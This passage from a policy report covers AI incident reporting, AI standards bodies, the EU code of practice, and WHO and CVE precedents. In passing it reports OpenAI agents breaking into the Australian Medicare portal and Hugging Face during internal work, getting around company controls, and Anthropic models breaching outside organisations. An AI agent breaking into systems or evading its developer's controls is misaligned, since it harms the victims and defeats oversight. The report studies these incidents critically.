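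The first word did not come through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) either. ASD works closely with the other members' agencies, but it learned of the breach from Services Australia. The alliance's cyber agencies had published general advice on AI threats in June, the month of the break-in. According to Cyber Daily's summary, they told organisations to install security updates faster and deal with old, unsupported systems. This was relevant to Services Australia, which was discussing retiring its old portal, but general advice could not alert the agency that an AI agent had already gained access.

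Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breaches on 23 September while he was in New York for the UN General Assembly, but the UN was only the setting for the announcement. His office had heard about the breaches from a minister's staff four days earlier. In *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, Smalley and Greig (2026) report that he called the incident "obviously unacceptable". Foreign governments that had heard nothing could learn of the incident then, 97 days after the break-in by the usual count.

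Journalists uncovered much of what is now known about the delays, although the first news in both main cases came from elsewhere. ABC News obtained OpenAI's email, and the Wall Street Journal worked out when Hugging Face heard. Without that reporting and the documents the senator requested, other governments would have learned that a breach had occurred but little about why the warning took so long.

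### Who must report an AI incident, and to whom

No Australian law required OpenAI to report its agent's behaviour. Companies still decide whether to report, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents.

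| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | In force when OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code of practice suggests five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger | Yes |
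| New York's RAISE Act | The state of New York | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws requires a developer to warn a foreign victim or a government outside the EU. California's law lets state officials pass reports to the federal government but does not require anyone to send them abroad. Once the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply, a national authority that receives a report of a serious incident will have to notify the European Commission immediately. Australia would learn of the incident through this process only if the Commission chose to share the report.

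The Medicare breach might not have triggered any of these duties anyway. California's law covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach, in which an agent copied health statistics, probably does not meet this definition. The Hugging Face attack comes closer because the agents got around OpenAI's controls.

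The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which could put an experimental model outside the law altogether. This gap is serious because OpenAI's agents broke into both Hugging Face and the Medicare portal during internal work.

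High reporting thresholds can keep regulators from missing important reports among trivial ones, such as an agent requesting the wrong web page. But the Medicare case was a useful warning because it did little damage. If a government requires reports only after people have died, it will be learning from the kind of accident it most wanted to prevent.

### The OECD's common form

The OECD has tried to address this problem by getting countries to describe incidents in the same way. Its definitions distinguish an AI incident, in which a system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. Its paper *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) lists 29 criteria for describing an event, including the harm and the system involved. Countries can use these criteria in their own reporting rules but do not have to.

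The OECD's incident database draws on news reports, so it cannot alert a government before journalists do. The Medicare breach could not have appeared there until Albanese spoke about it, more than a week after the portal went offline.

The common form would be more useful after a warning has arrived. If Australia and Japan recorded break-ins by agents under the same headings, they could see whether the same kind of failure was happening in both countries. The form's hazard category would also let them record near misses, which the American and European laws mostly leave out. But in these cases, only someone at OpenAI could have filled in the form.

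### Australia's plans

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that his government had ordered in September. One is that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Another is to protect developers that promptly disclose incidents and near misses, so that fear of punishment does not keep them quiet.

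The published recommendations create no duty and set no starting date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), although some newspapers described them as a new obligation. The Australian government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, along with a regulator that can impose penalties and test models. It has not said how quickly companies would have to report incidents or exactly what would count as one.

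OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome a reporting law. OpenAI's Kwon said a law would set clear expectations, after the company had tried to invent its own standard and got it wrong. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also promised to work with Australia on how developers and governments should disclose and respond to such incidents.

An Australian law would have limits. OpenAI has good reason to comply because it sells its products and has staff in Australia. A foreign developer with no business there could ignore the law, and a country with a smaller market might struggle to enforce a similar one even against OpenAI. The Australian law would also protect only Australia, since the duty under consideration is to notify the Australian government.

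### What would have shortened the delay

Australia and the United States both belonged to the UN, the OECD, the Network and Five Eyes when the agent entered the Medicare portal. Adding members to any of these bodies would not have brought the news sooner, because OpenAI had the information and no rule clearly required the company to share it.

A legal reporting duty could have removed much of the 30-day wait. A 72-hour deadline, counted from 11 August, would have required OpenAI to send its message by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. California's 15-day deadline would have required it by 26 August. Both estimates assume that the duty covered the breach and required OpenAI to notify Australia. A report to California alone would have helped Services Australia only if a California official had passed it on.

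Even the strictest of these deadlines would not have shortened the first 54 days, the longest part of the delay, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the break-in. The remedy for that was better monitoring. OpenAI has since begun to monitor its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Kwon credited this change for New South Wales being notified within 48 hours. A reporting law without a duty to monitor could even make matters worse, because a company could avoid having incidents to report by not looking for them.

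A treaty that required every state to make its developers warn foreign victims would protect Kenya as well as Australia. The argument that such a wide agreement is the best approach has some merit, because a victim can be in any country and most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. But California, where many leading developers are based, could protect both countries now by adding foreign victims to its own law. A treaty would add most where a developer's home government refuses to act, and such a government is unlikely to sign.

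Wider participation would more directly reduce the delay after OpenAI sent the warning. OpenAI had more than 100 organisations to notify and had to find the right person in each country. In Australia, it chose an inbox that staff opened once a day. With a shared directory of government contacts who answer at any hour, the email could have reached ASD directly, up to five days sooner. Any of the existing bodies could keep such a directory, and it would become more useful with each country that joined. It would not need Washington's support, because the companies could use it themselves.

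## Technical standards and company reporting frameworks

AI developers also work under common rules that diplomats did not negotiate. Engineers write technical standards, companies answer an OECD questionnaire about their safety work, and the European Union has a code of practice for developers that offer models there. Of the four tasks, these arrangements mainly help with common test methods and standards. American companies take part in all three arrangements, although their government rejects global governance of AI.

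### How ISO and IEC write an AI standard

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run it as part of JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. By September 2025 it had 49 participating members, 26 observers and more than 800 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). It had published 40 documents and was working on another 61.

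Each member is a national standards body. The rules in ISO/IEC (2026) and a plain guide from ISO describe how a proposal becomes a standard:

1. A proposal needs at least five participating members that support it and nominate experts.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft and revises it until they agree.
3. The committee's members comment on the draft for at least eight weeks. The chair then decides whether there is consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interest. It does not have to be unanimous.
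4. All national standards bodies, including those outside the committee, vote on the draft for 12 weeks.
5. If the experts make technical changes after that vote, the national bodies vote again for six weeks. Nobody can make further technical changes after the final vote.

National bodies nominate experts, who then act in a personal capacity. A Microsoft engineer who joins through the American standards body does not officially speak for that body or for the US government. But employers usually pay for their engineers' time, so company interests still shape the drafts. An expert or member that keeps objecting has a right to be heard, but ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is not a veto.

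### What one vote is worth

A draft passes only if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions do not count.

Suppose all 49 participating members of SC 42 vote on a draft, along with 11 other national bodies. The table shows what happens if one participating member does not vote.

| Ballot | Participating members in favour | All votes against | Result |
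|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 36 of 49 (73.5%) | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | Approved |
| One supporter stays away | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 14 of 59 (23.7%) | Approved |
| One opponent stays away | 36 of 48 (75.0%) | 13 of 59 (22.0%) | Approved |
| Closer ballot, everyone votes | 36 of 49 (73.5%) | 15 of 60 (25.0%) | Approved |
| Closer ballot, one supporter stays away | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 15 of 59 (25.4%) | Rejected |

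One absence changes either percentage by less than two points, so it affects the result only when the vote is very close. Blocking a draft in this example takes 16 votes against, so the United States and China would need 14 other members to vote with them.

National bodies can also reverse a rejection. In September 2007 they voted down a draft standard for Microsoft's office document formats. After a meeting on their comments, they had 30 days to change their votes. The draft then passed with 75 per cent of participating members in favour and 14 per cent of all votes against, as Quality Digest reported.

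ISO's rules also make it hard to vote against a standard for purely political reasons. A national body's no vote counts only if it gives technical reasons. When the United States voted against the UN panel's members, it objected on grounds of sovereignty and the UN's mandate. In an ISO ballot, a no vote with only those objections would not have counted.

### Why leaving UN bodies would not remove American experts

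The US member of ISO is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation. A president can order government agencies to leave an international body, as Trump did in January 2026, but that order does not end ANSI's membership. ANSI delegates the detailed work on AI to a committee whose participants include IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Lockheed Martin, according to INCITS, the American standards organisation that runs it.

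Americans also hold some of the most influential posts in SC 42. According to ISO, ANSI runs its secretariat, and Wael Diab, an American, is its chair until the end of 2027. The committee gives the European Commission, the OECD, the ITU and UNESCO a formal link to its work but no vote. The United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, but this will not affect ANSI's membership of SC 42.

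China's position is different because its member, the Standardization Administration of China, is a government body. Beijing could withdraw it directly, but so far China has taken an active part. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists a Chinese expert as leader of the working group on computational methods in November 2024, and experts from Canada, Ireland, Japan, Britain and other countries as leaders of other groups. American and Chinese engineers could therefore still work on the same texts in 2025, when their governments held no known talks on AI.

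The US government can still interfere with this work. It could tell its specialists at NIST to stop attending standards meetings, or use export controls to limit what American engineers may discuss there. After it put the Chinese company Huawei on an export blacklist in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could share technical information with Huawei's engineers in these meetings. In 2020 the Commerce Department changed its rules to allow this.

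If American experts left, losing their knowledge would matter far more than losing one vote. A working group without American developers' experience of frontier models could easily write a test that does not suit the newest systems. American developers might also be slower to adopt a standard they did not help write. Some could still take part through their offices abroad. For example, a multinational's British staff can join through the British standards body.

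The United States would also give up control of the secretariat, which sets agendas and handles comments on drafts. The secretariat must set aside its national position, but whoever runs it still learns about every project early. ANSI would have to give at least 12 months' notice, and any other participating member, including China's standards body, could then offer to take over.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 covers

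SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. The organisation has to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, check whether they work and correct mistakes. The standard applies to a bank that buys a chatbot as well as to a company that builds one.

A company can pay an independent auditor to certify that it meets the standard. SC 42 has since published rules for these auditors (ISO/IEC 42006) and guidance on assessing an AI system's impact (ISO/IEC 42005). These documents make certification more consistent between countries, which helps a customer in Brazil who cannot inspect a supplier in California.

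An ISO/IEC 42001 audit checks how a company manages risk, not how dangerous its model is. The standard has no test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon, break into a network or escape human control, and it sets no level of ability at which a developer must stop. Two certified laboratories could therefore choose very different limits and release models that differ greatly in danger.

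Anthropic announced in January 2025 that its management system had been certified, but its models still broke into three outside organisations in 2026. A foreign government therefore cannot take the certificate as evidence that a developer can contain its agents. The certificate still has some value, because no management system prevents every mistake.

Some of SC 42's newer projects come closer to frontier safety, including work on reporting AI incidents, on the risks of generative AI and on a series of standards for testing AI systems. But the committee's timetable is slow. Its 2025 plan puts the standard for testing systems that keep learning after release at five years or more, and lists artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) only as a "potential" topic over the same period.

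The procedure explains part of the delay. The committee approved the project plan for ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2020 and published the standard in December 2023. The comment period and the two votes alone can take 26 weeks. According to research that the UN panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete could double in that time.

A slow process harms management standards less than testing standards. Advice to name a responsible person and keep records will still make sense in five years, while a fixed set of hacking puzzles may be too easy by the time members have voted on it. SC 42 could standardise how to choose and report a test, as the Network's guide does, and leave the test itself to a body that can update it quickly.

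### Europe's standards for the AI Act

European standards can have legal consequences that ISO standards do not. The European Commission asks two regional standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and then reviews them. If it finds that a standard accurately reflects the law, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the legal duty unless evidence shows otherwise.

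The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). Using it is still voluntary. Irish law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that it gives a presumption of conformity with the Act's quality management requirements in Article 17.

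The standard covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Even a simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk. Frontier models, which are very capable general-purpose models, come under a separate part of the law.

Europe could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged for this purpose. The *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) from BSI, the British standards body, compared Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. Neither standard includes the compliance strategy that the Act requires. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore has more to do before it can rely on that certificate in Europe.

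The standards are late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have them ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee had warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) still described standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as future parts of the set.

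In July 2026 the EU postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which made the change, gives delays in the technical standards as one reason. The new dates are fixed, so companies will have to comply even if the remaining standards are late again.

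In October the European Commission proposed reforms to cut the average time it takes to develop a European standard from about six years to four. The reforms would also let companies use some unfinished results to show that they comply, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026). Four years is still a long time in AI, so letting companies use unfinished results could matter more than shortening the average.

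The complaints concern openness as well as speed. On 27 November the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions, called for more transparency in how these organisations write AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request is reasonable because a standard with legal effect functions partly as legislation. A small drafting group makes the problem worse if outsiders cannot see who belongs to it or which comments it rejects.

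European standards also spread beyond the EU. BSI published EN 18286 as a British standard in July, and BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) presents it as useful to any organisation. A British company that sells in France can therefore use a British edition of the same text. SC 42 cooperates with the European committee and is preparing joint specifications on the safety of machinery and other equipment that uses AI.

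### American work on standards for AI agents

The US government still supports AI standards, but it prefers that industry write them and that American organisations lead. In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American AI safety institute, began an initiative on standards for AI agents. The initiative supports American participation in international standards bodies, shared open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents.

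The work on identity could produce the identifiers that a victim needs to trace an intruding agent to its company. These identifiers would have to keep working even if an agent tries to get around its limits, and an attacker could leave them out, so they would help most with accidents.

Companies can agree on a technical protocol much faster than SC 42 can. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, in November 2024. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all adopted it within about a year, without a vote by national bodies. They had a commercial reason to adopt it, because a tool that works with one company's model then works with the others. Companies don't get that benefit from a standard that makes agents slower or more restricted, so its adoption is more likely to require a law or demand from customers.

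The American initiative is compatible with the administration's hostility to global governance because the resulting standards are voluntary and no international body controls them. If American organisations take their drafts to SC 42, Chinese members can comment and vote on them. Even if Washington does not call this multilateral cooperation, dozens of countries would be agreeing on a text under common rules.

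### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 group of rich democracies began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. That October it published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 recommended actions. The OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025 so that companies could explain how they follow the code. A company that takes part describes in its own words:

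- how it identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages those risks and protects its systems;
- what it publishes about its models;
- how it organises responsibility for AI and handles incidents;
- how it helps people recognise AI-generated content;
- what safety research it does or pays for;
- how its work benefits society.

The OECD publishes the answers that organisations submit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to report, alongside Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NTT. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann told a session in New Delhi that 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted reports by February 2026, according to Digital Watch.

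The number of companies that have reported is a weak measure of coverage. It includes companies that mainly use or adapt other developers' models, while some developers of frontier models have not reported. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD.

Nobody verifies the answers companies give the OECD, which does not inspect their laboratories, repeat their tests or penalise omissions. A company that says it tests for biological risks may have run a thorough study or asked a few questions. Readers can compare the answers with each other and with what companies publish elsewhere, but they cannot see what a company has withheld.

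The reports still save effort for governments that have no access to the developers. An official in Nairobi can read how several companies handle the same problem without negotiating with each of them. Journalists and regulators can also hold a company to its public answers. If a company describes a process for notifying people affected by incidents and then waits a month to use it, they can cite the company's own description.

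The framework cannot transmit the warning itself, because companies use it to describe their general practices rather than report events as they happen. According to Digital Watch's account of the session, a possible next step is for companies and governments to share more information about failures and near misses, perhaps through an international incident response centre. Such a centre would need staff on call at all hours and companies willing to report bad news, neither of which the questionnaire requires.

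### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must all document their models, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks. The law presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

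The law leaves the details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in about ten months with comments from companies, governments and campaign groups. Its safety and security chapter is far more specific about frontier risks than ISO/IEC 42001. Signatories promise to assess four kinds of risk in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They also promise to set limits for these risks before release, to let independent evaluators test their models in most cases, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model.

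Developers of general-purpose AI models must comply with the EU AI Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code of practice. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies, while one that refuses must show this another way and can expect more questions. The Act allows this use of the code until a European standard for these models is ready, which CEN and CENELEC have not yet produced.

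#### Who signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

xAI's choice is interesting because it accepted the chapter that deals with severe risks and rejected those on transparency and copyright. Meta's refusal was a rejection of the whole code, but it did not free the company from the law. Both companies later signed the White House accord, which asks for much less, so they seem to object to particular European requirements more than to every outside commitment on safety.

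#### How the code reaches other countries

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European rules through companies' own choices. A company that wants European customers has to meet European rules, and it often finds it cheaper to make one global product than two.

One market's rules can affect models offered elsewhere, especially when they require tests before release. If OpenAI checks a new model for dangerous biological knowledge to sell it in Germany, the results also apply to the model it offers in Kenya, because it would make little sense to train a safer model only for Europeans.

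It works less well for restrictions that a company can apply by location, as xAI did in the Grok case. A company can also delay a product in Europe or not release it there. The code has little influence over models that a developer uses only internally, as in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also demand documents, test a model or have outside experts test it, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe.

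*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that the AI Office reported on its enforcement work to an advisory forum on 16 November. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules. Asking questions after an incident is a modest use of the Commission's powers, but no other arrangement described here lets an authority outside the United States compel an American developer to answer.

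The United States has no vote on how the EU applies the AI Act, but its political pressure could weaken enforcement. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The Commission may hesitate to impose a large fine if it expects the United States to retaliate against European carmakers.

### Speed, reach and verification

| | ISO/IEC standards | Hiroshima reports | EU code of practice |
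|---|---|---|---|
| Time to produce | About three years for ISO/IEC 42001 | About 18 months from the code of conduct to the first reports | About ten months of drafting |
| United States | ANSI is a member and runs SC 42's secretariat | Several leading developers report | Most leading developers signed; Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter |
| China | Full member that has led a working group | Outside the G7 and the OECD | No major developer on the first list of signatories |
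| Who checks | Private auditors, where a company seeks certification | Nobody | The EU's AI Office, with fines since August 2026 |

The EU code is the strongest of the three for frontier safety, since it lists the severe risks and is backed by an authority. The EU did not need a worldwide negotiation because developers were unwilling to lose its market. Few other governments have such a market. Kenya could adopt the same text, but OpenAI would have much less reason to comply with it there.

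The code's influence on China is weaker. The AI Act applies to a Chinese developer that offers a model in the EU, whether or not it has signed the code. But the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European office, and it could not recall a model whose weights Europeans had already downloaded.

SC 42 has the best access to China, because Chinese experts help write its standards and China's national body votes on them. Several Network members, including Britain, Japan and the United States, also have national bodies in SC 42. One of those bodies could propose the Network's guide to automatic testing as the basis for an international standard, if four others agreed to support it and nominate experts. Chinese engineers would then help revise a method China did not help write, without China having to join the Network. If the work took as long as ISO/IEC 42001 did,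 the standard would come out around 2030.

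## Two precedents outside AI: the WHO and the CVE vulnerability list

Most international work on AI safety began in 2023 or later, so nobody yet knows how it would fare after years without American support. International cooperation has a longer record in public health and software security. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, but its scientists still help choose the world's influenza vaccines. The United States had not withdrawn from the CVE programme, which numbers software vulnerabilities, but the programme nearly stopped in April 2025 because an American contract was expiring.

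### How the influenza network works

Influenza viruses change constantly, so last year's vaccine may protect poorly against this year's virus. WHO runs a laboratory network, the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, to keep up with them:

1. National influenza centres collect and test samples from patients. The network covers more than 130 countries.
2. They send some of the samples to seven larger laboratories, called collaborating centres. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs one of them. Others are in Beijing, London, Melbourne and Tokyo.
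3. The collaborating centres read the viruses' genes and check whether antibodies from existing vaccines still recognise them.
4. Twice a year, experts compare the results and recommend strains for the next vaccine. They meet in February for the northern winter and in September for the southern one.
5. National regulators and manufacturers use the recommendations to license and produce vaccines.

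The experts also look at bird flu and other animal viruses that have infected people. According to WHO (2026), they decide whether laboratories should prepare new vaccine viruses in case one of these animal viruses causes a pandemic.

American and Chinese laboratories therefore do the same job in the same network. Neither country could do it well alone, because a strain that makes people sick in Atlanta next winter may be circulating in Asia or South America now.

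### What the American exit changed

President Trump ordered the US withdrawal from WHO on his first day in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. It was separate from the withdrawals from 66 international organizations in his January 2026 memorandum. Within days of the 2025 order, the administration told CDC staff to stop working with WHO, but they still took part online in its February meeting to choose flu vaccine strains.

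The same thing happened after the exit became final. About 50 scientists met for a week in Istanbul in February 2026 to choose strains, and the CDC took part by video, according to NPR's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026). The US health department said its staff would offer expertise and share surveillance data, but that the decision to leave WHO stood. The resulting vaccine includes a virus from Pennsylvania that the CDC had analysed, so American data was still reaching the network. WHO also invited the collaborating centres to the September 2026 meeting, but its announcement does not show which of them attended.

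Losing American money did more immediate damage than losing American membership. WHO pays to ship virus samples, and the United States had been its largest funder. Shipments fell in 2025 when the American money stopped. Many richer countries then paid for their own shipments, so WHO could spend its remaining money on samples from poorer countries. Wenqing Zhang, who heads WHO's work on respiratory threats, told reporters that the number of viruses shared had since risen and that the experts had enough to make the right choice.

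Zhang has an obvious reason to reassure people. Dan Jernigan, who led the CDC's centre for emerging infectious diseases until 2025, told NPR that the recovery "does not mean things are back to normal", because WHO is still short of money. WHO's wider finances support Jernigan's view. Its members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, down from the $5.3 billion first proposed. In November 2025, WHO told them its workforce would shrink by nearly a quarter by mid-2026. The United States also left without paying about $260 million in dues.

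Argentina announced its withdrawal two weeks after Trump's order. Most members stayed, and in May 2025 they agreed to raise their regular dues by 20 per cent. The increase covers only part of the funding gap, but it shows that other governments were willing to pay more to keep the organisation going.

Jernigan also worried that scientists attending by video would have less say. The committee discusses the evidence at length, and CDC researchers have traditionally had a lot of influence. If they lose it, the committee might pick a virus that matches the strains in other countries better than those in the United States. In February 2026, the committee still chose subclade K, the variant that had driven the American flu season. But subclade K had also caused a surge in other countries, so those countries had their own reasons to want it. A season in which the American strains differ from everyone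 else's would be a better test of whether CDC researchers have lost influence.

### What bilateral agreements replaced

After leaving WHO, the United States put more weight on health agreements with individual governments. It signed the first with Kenya in December 2025, promising up to $1.6 billion over five years, while Kenya agreed to increase its own health spending. A Kenyan court soon suspended the parts of the agreement that would transfer health data, after a consumer group complained about privacy.

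These agreements mainly replace earlier American aid for problems such as HIV and malaria. They can also give the United States information about outbreaks in the partner country, but they are a poor substitute for the influenza network. The United States would need more than 100 of them, including one with China, to collect the same samples. Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist at Brown University, told NPR that the administration had run into the fact that "there is no other way to protect the nation".

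Her explanation is convincing, and it limits what the case can prove. The technical exchange continued after the United States left WHO because the country still needed it and WHO still paid for shipments and called the meetings. Nobody has tested whether the laboratories could carry on without WHO. The CDC also takes part voluntarily, so a future health secretary could end its participation with a single instruction.

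### How far influenza resembles AI

The CDC is in a similar position to the American AI safety institute. Specialists at both kept working with colleagues abroad after politicians had rejected a larger institution.

However, a laboratory that shares a flu virus's genes gives away nothing it hoped to sell, while an AI developer that shares a test result may reveal to competitors what its next model can do. The United States also has less to gain from sharing in AI. It needs virus samples from other countries because a dangerous virus can emerge anywhere, but American officials can learn about most frontier models at home. They depend on foreign warnings mainly when an AI agent from another country breaks into American systems.

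In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with an agreement that requires manufacturers using the network to contribute money and set aside vaccines or other supplies for poorer countries. This is good evidence for the value of a multilateral forum, because the dispute was about who benefits from the science, and the laboratories could not have settled that themselves. Governments at the Geneva AI session made a similar demand when they put computing power and training first.

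### How a software flaw gets its number

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which began in 1999, gives each publicly known software flaw a number, such as CVE-2023-40224, so a software company in Japan and a hospital in Germany can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. No treaty governs the programme. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs it under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

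Hundreds of companies, agencies and research groups have permission to assign the numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) call them numbering authorities and give each a defined scope, such as one company's products. Suppose a researcher in Singapore finds a flaw in a German company's software:

1. The researcher reports it to the company. If the company is a numbering authority, it has the first chance to assign a number.
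2. The company decides whether the problem counts. It has to affect security, for example by giving an attacker more access. Simply flooding a server with traffic usually doesn't qualify, and two faults that cause harm only in combination get one number.
3. The company assigns the number and writes a record, which it ideally publishes when it discloses the flaw.
4. If the company is not a numbering authority, it or the researcher can apply to MITRE, which acts as the authority of last resort. MITRE's form asks for the product, its version, the type of problem, a description and a reference.

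A company that thinks a record is wrong can dispute it. Every numbering authority must also give the programme an email address and a phone number, keep them current and respond in good time, and an automated reply does not count as a response. Such rules would have been useful in the Medicare case, where OpenAI's warning went to an inbox that staff opened once a day.

### The day the contract nearly ran out

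On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned in a letter that its contract would expire the next day and that the government apparently did not intend to renew it. Without the contract, the programme would have added no new records and its website would eventually have closed, though the old records would have stayed available on GitHub, a code-sharing site. That evening CISA used an option in the $57.8 million contract to extend it for 11 months (The Record, *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months*), and the service never stopped.

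CISA and MITRE explained the scare differently. CISA's *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* blamed "a contract administration issue" and denied any funding problem. But MITRE's vice-president, Yosry Barsoum, said that CISA had "identified incremental funding" to keep the programme going, which suggests that the money had not been settled. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Welcome Global Cybersecurity Vulnerability Enumeration Launch* reported that the administration's cost-cutting office had also cancelled more than $28 million of MITRE's contracts. Even if CISA is right, a paperwork problem in one agency could have interrupted a service used worldwide.

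American taxpayers paid for only about 2,264 of the new records on the CVE list in the six months to September 2025, or 9.6 per cent of the total. About 300 other organisations contributed records, including companies and agencies in Germany, India, Japan and Singapore. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo*, the source of these figures, reports that the US government's contract pays for the website and about a dozen analysts. The other organisations could find and describe flaws without American help, but they all published through a single system that the US government paid for.

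### The substitutes

Alternatives appeared within a day, as The Stack noted at the time.

| Substitute | Who is behind it | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| CVE Foundation | Members of the CVE Board | A plan to move the programme to a non-profit with several sponsors |
| GCVE | Luxembourg's computer incident response centre | A separate numbering system and a database that combines more than 25 public sources |
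| European Vulnerability Database | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | A European catalogue of flaws |
| Reserved CVE numbers | VulnCheck, a private company | A stock of numbers to use if the central system failed |

This happened quickly partly because the organisers had already spent a year planning the foundation, and partly because anyone building a new database could start from public records. An AI safety institute that lost access to an unreleased American model could not use public records to replace it.

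The CVE list is valuable mainly because everybody uses it, so a second list creates its own problems. GCVE lets its members assign numbers without central approval, which removes a bottleneck. It also keeps the old numbers in a form that existing security software can still read, such as GCVE-0-2023-40224 for CVE-2023-40224. But DCOD's *Gestion des vulnérabilités* (2026) warns of duplicates and a fragmented record. If two organisations give one flaw different new numbers, a hospital might count it twice or fail to realise that it has already installed the fix.

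As a compromise, ENISA has taken on more responsibility inside the CVE programme. By August 2026 it supervised 20 numbering organisations, eight of which had moved over from MITRE (Bada, 2026, *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois*). NATO's communications agency is one of the newer members. The arrangement gives Europe staff and experience it would need in another crisis, but not control of the central system, which still depends on the contract between CISA and MITRE.

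### Who pays now

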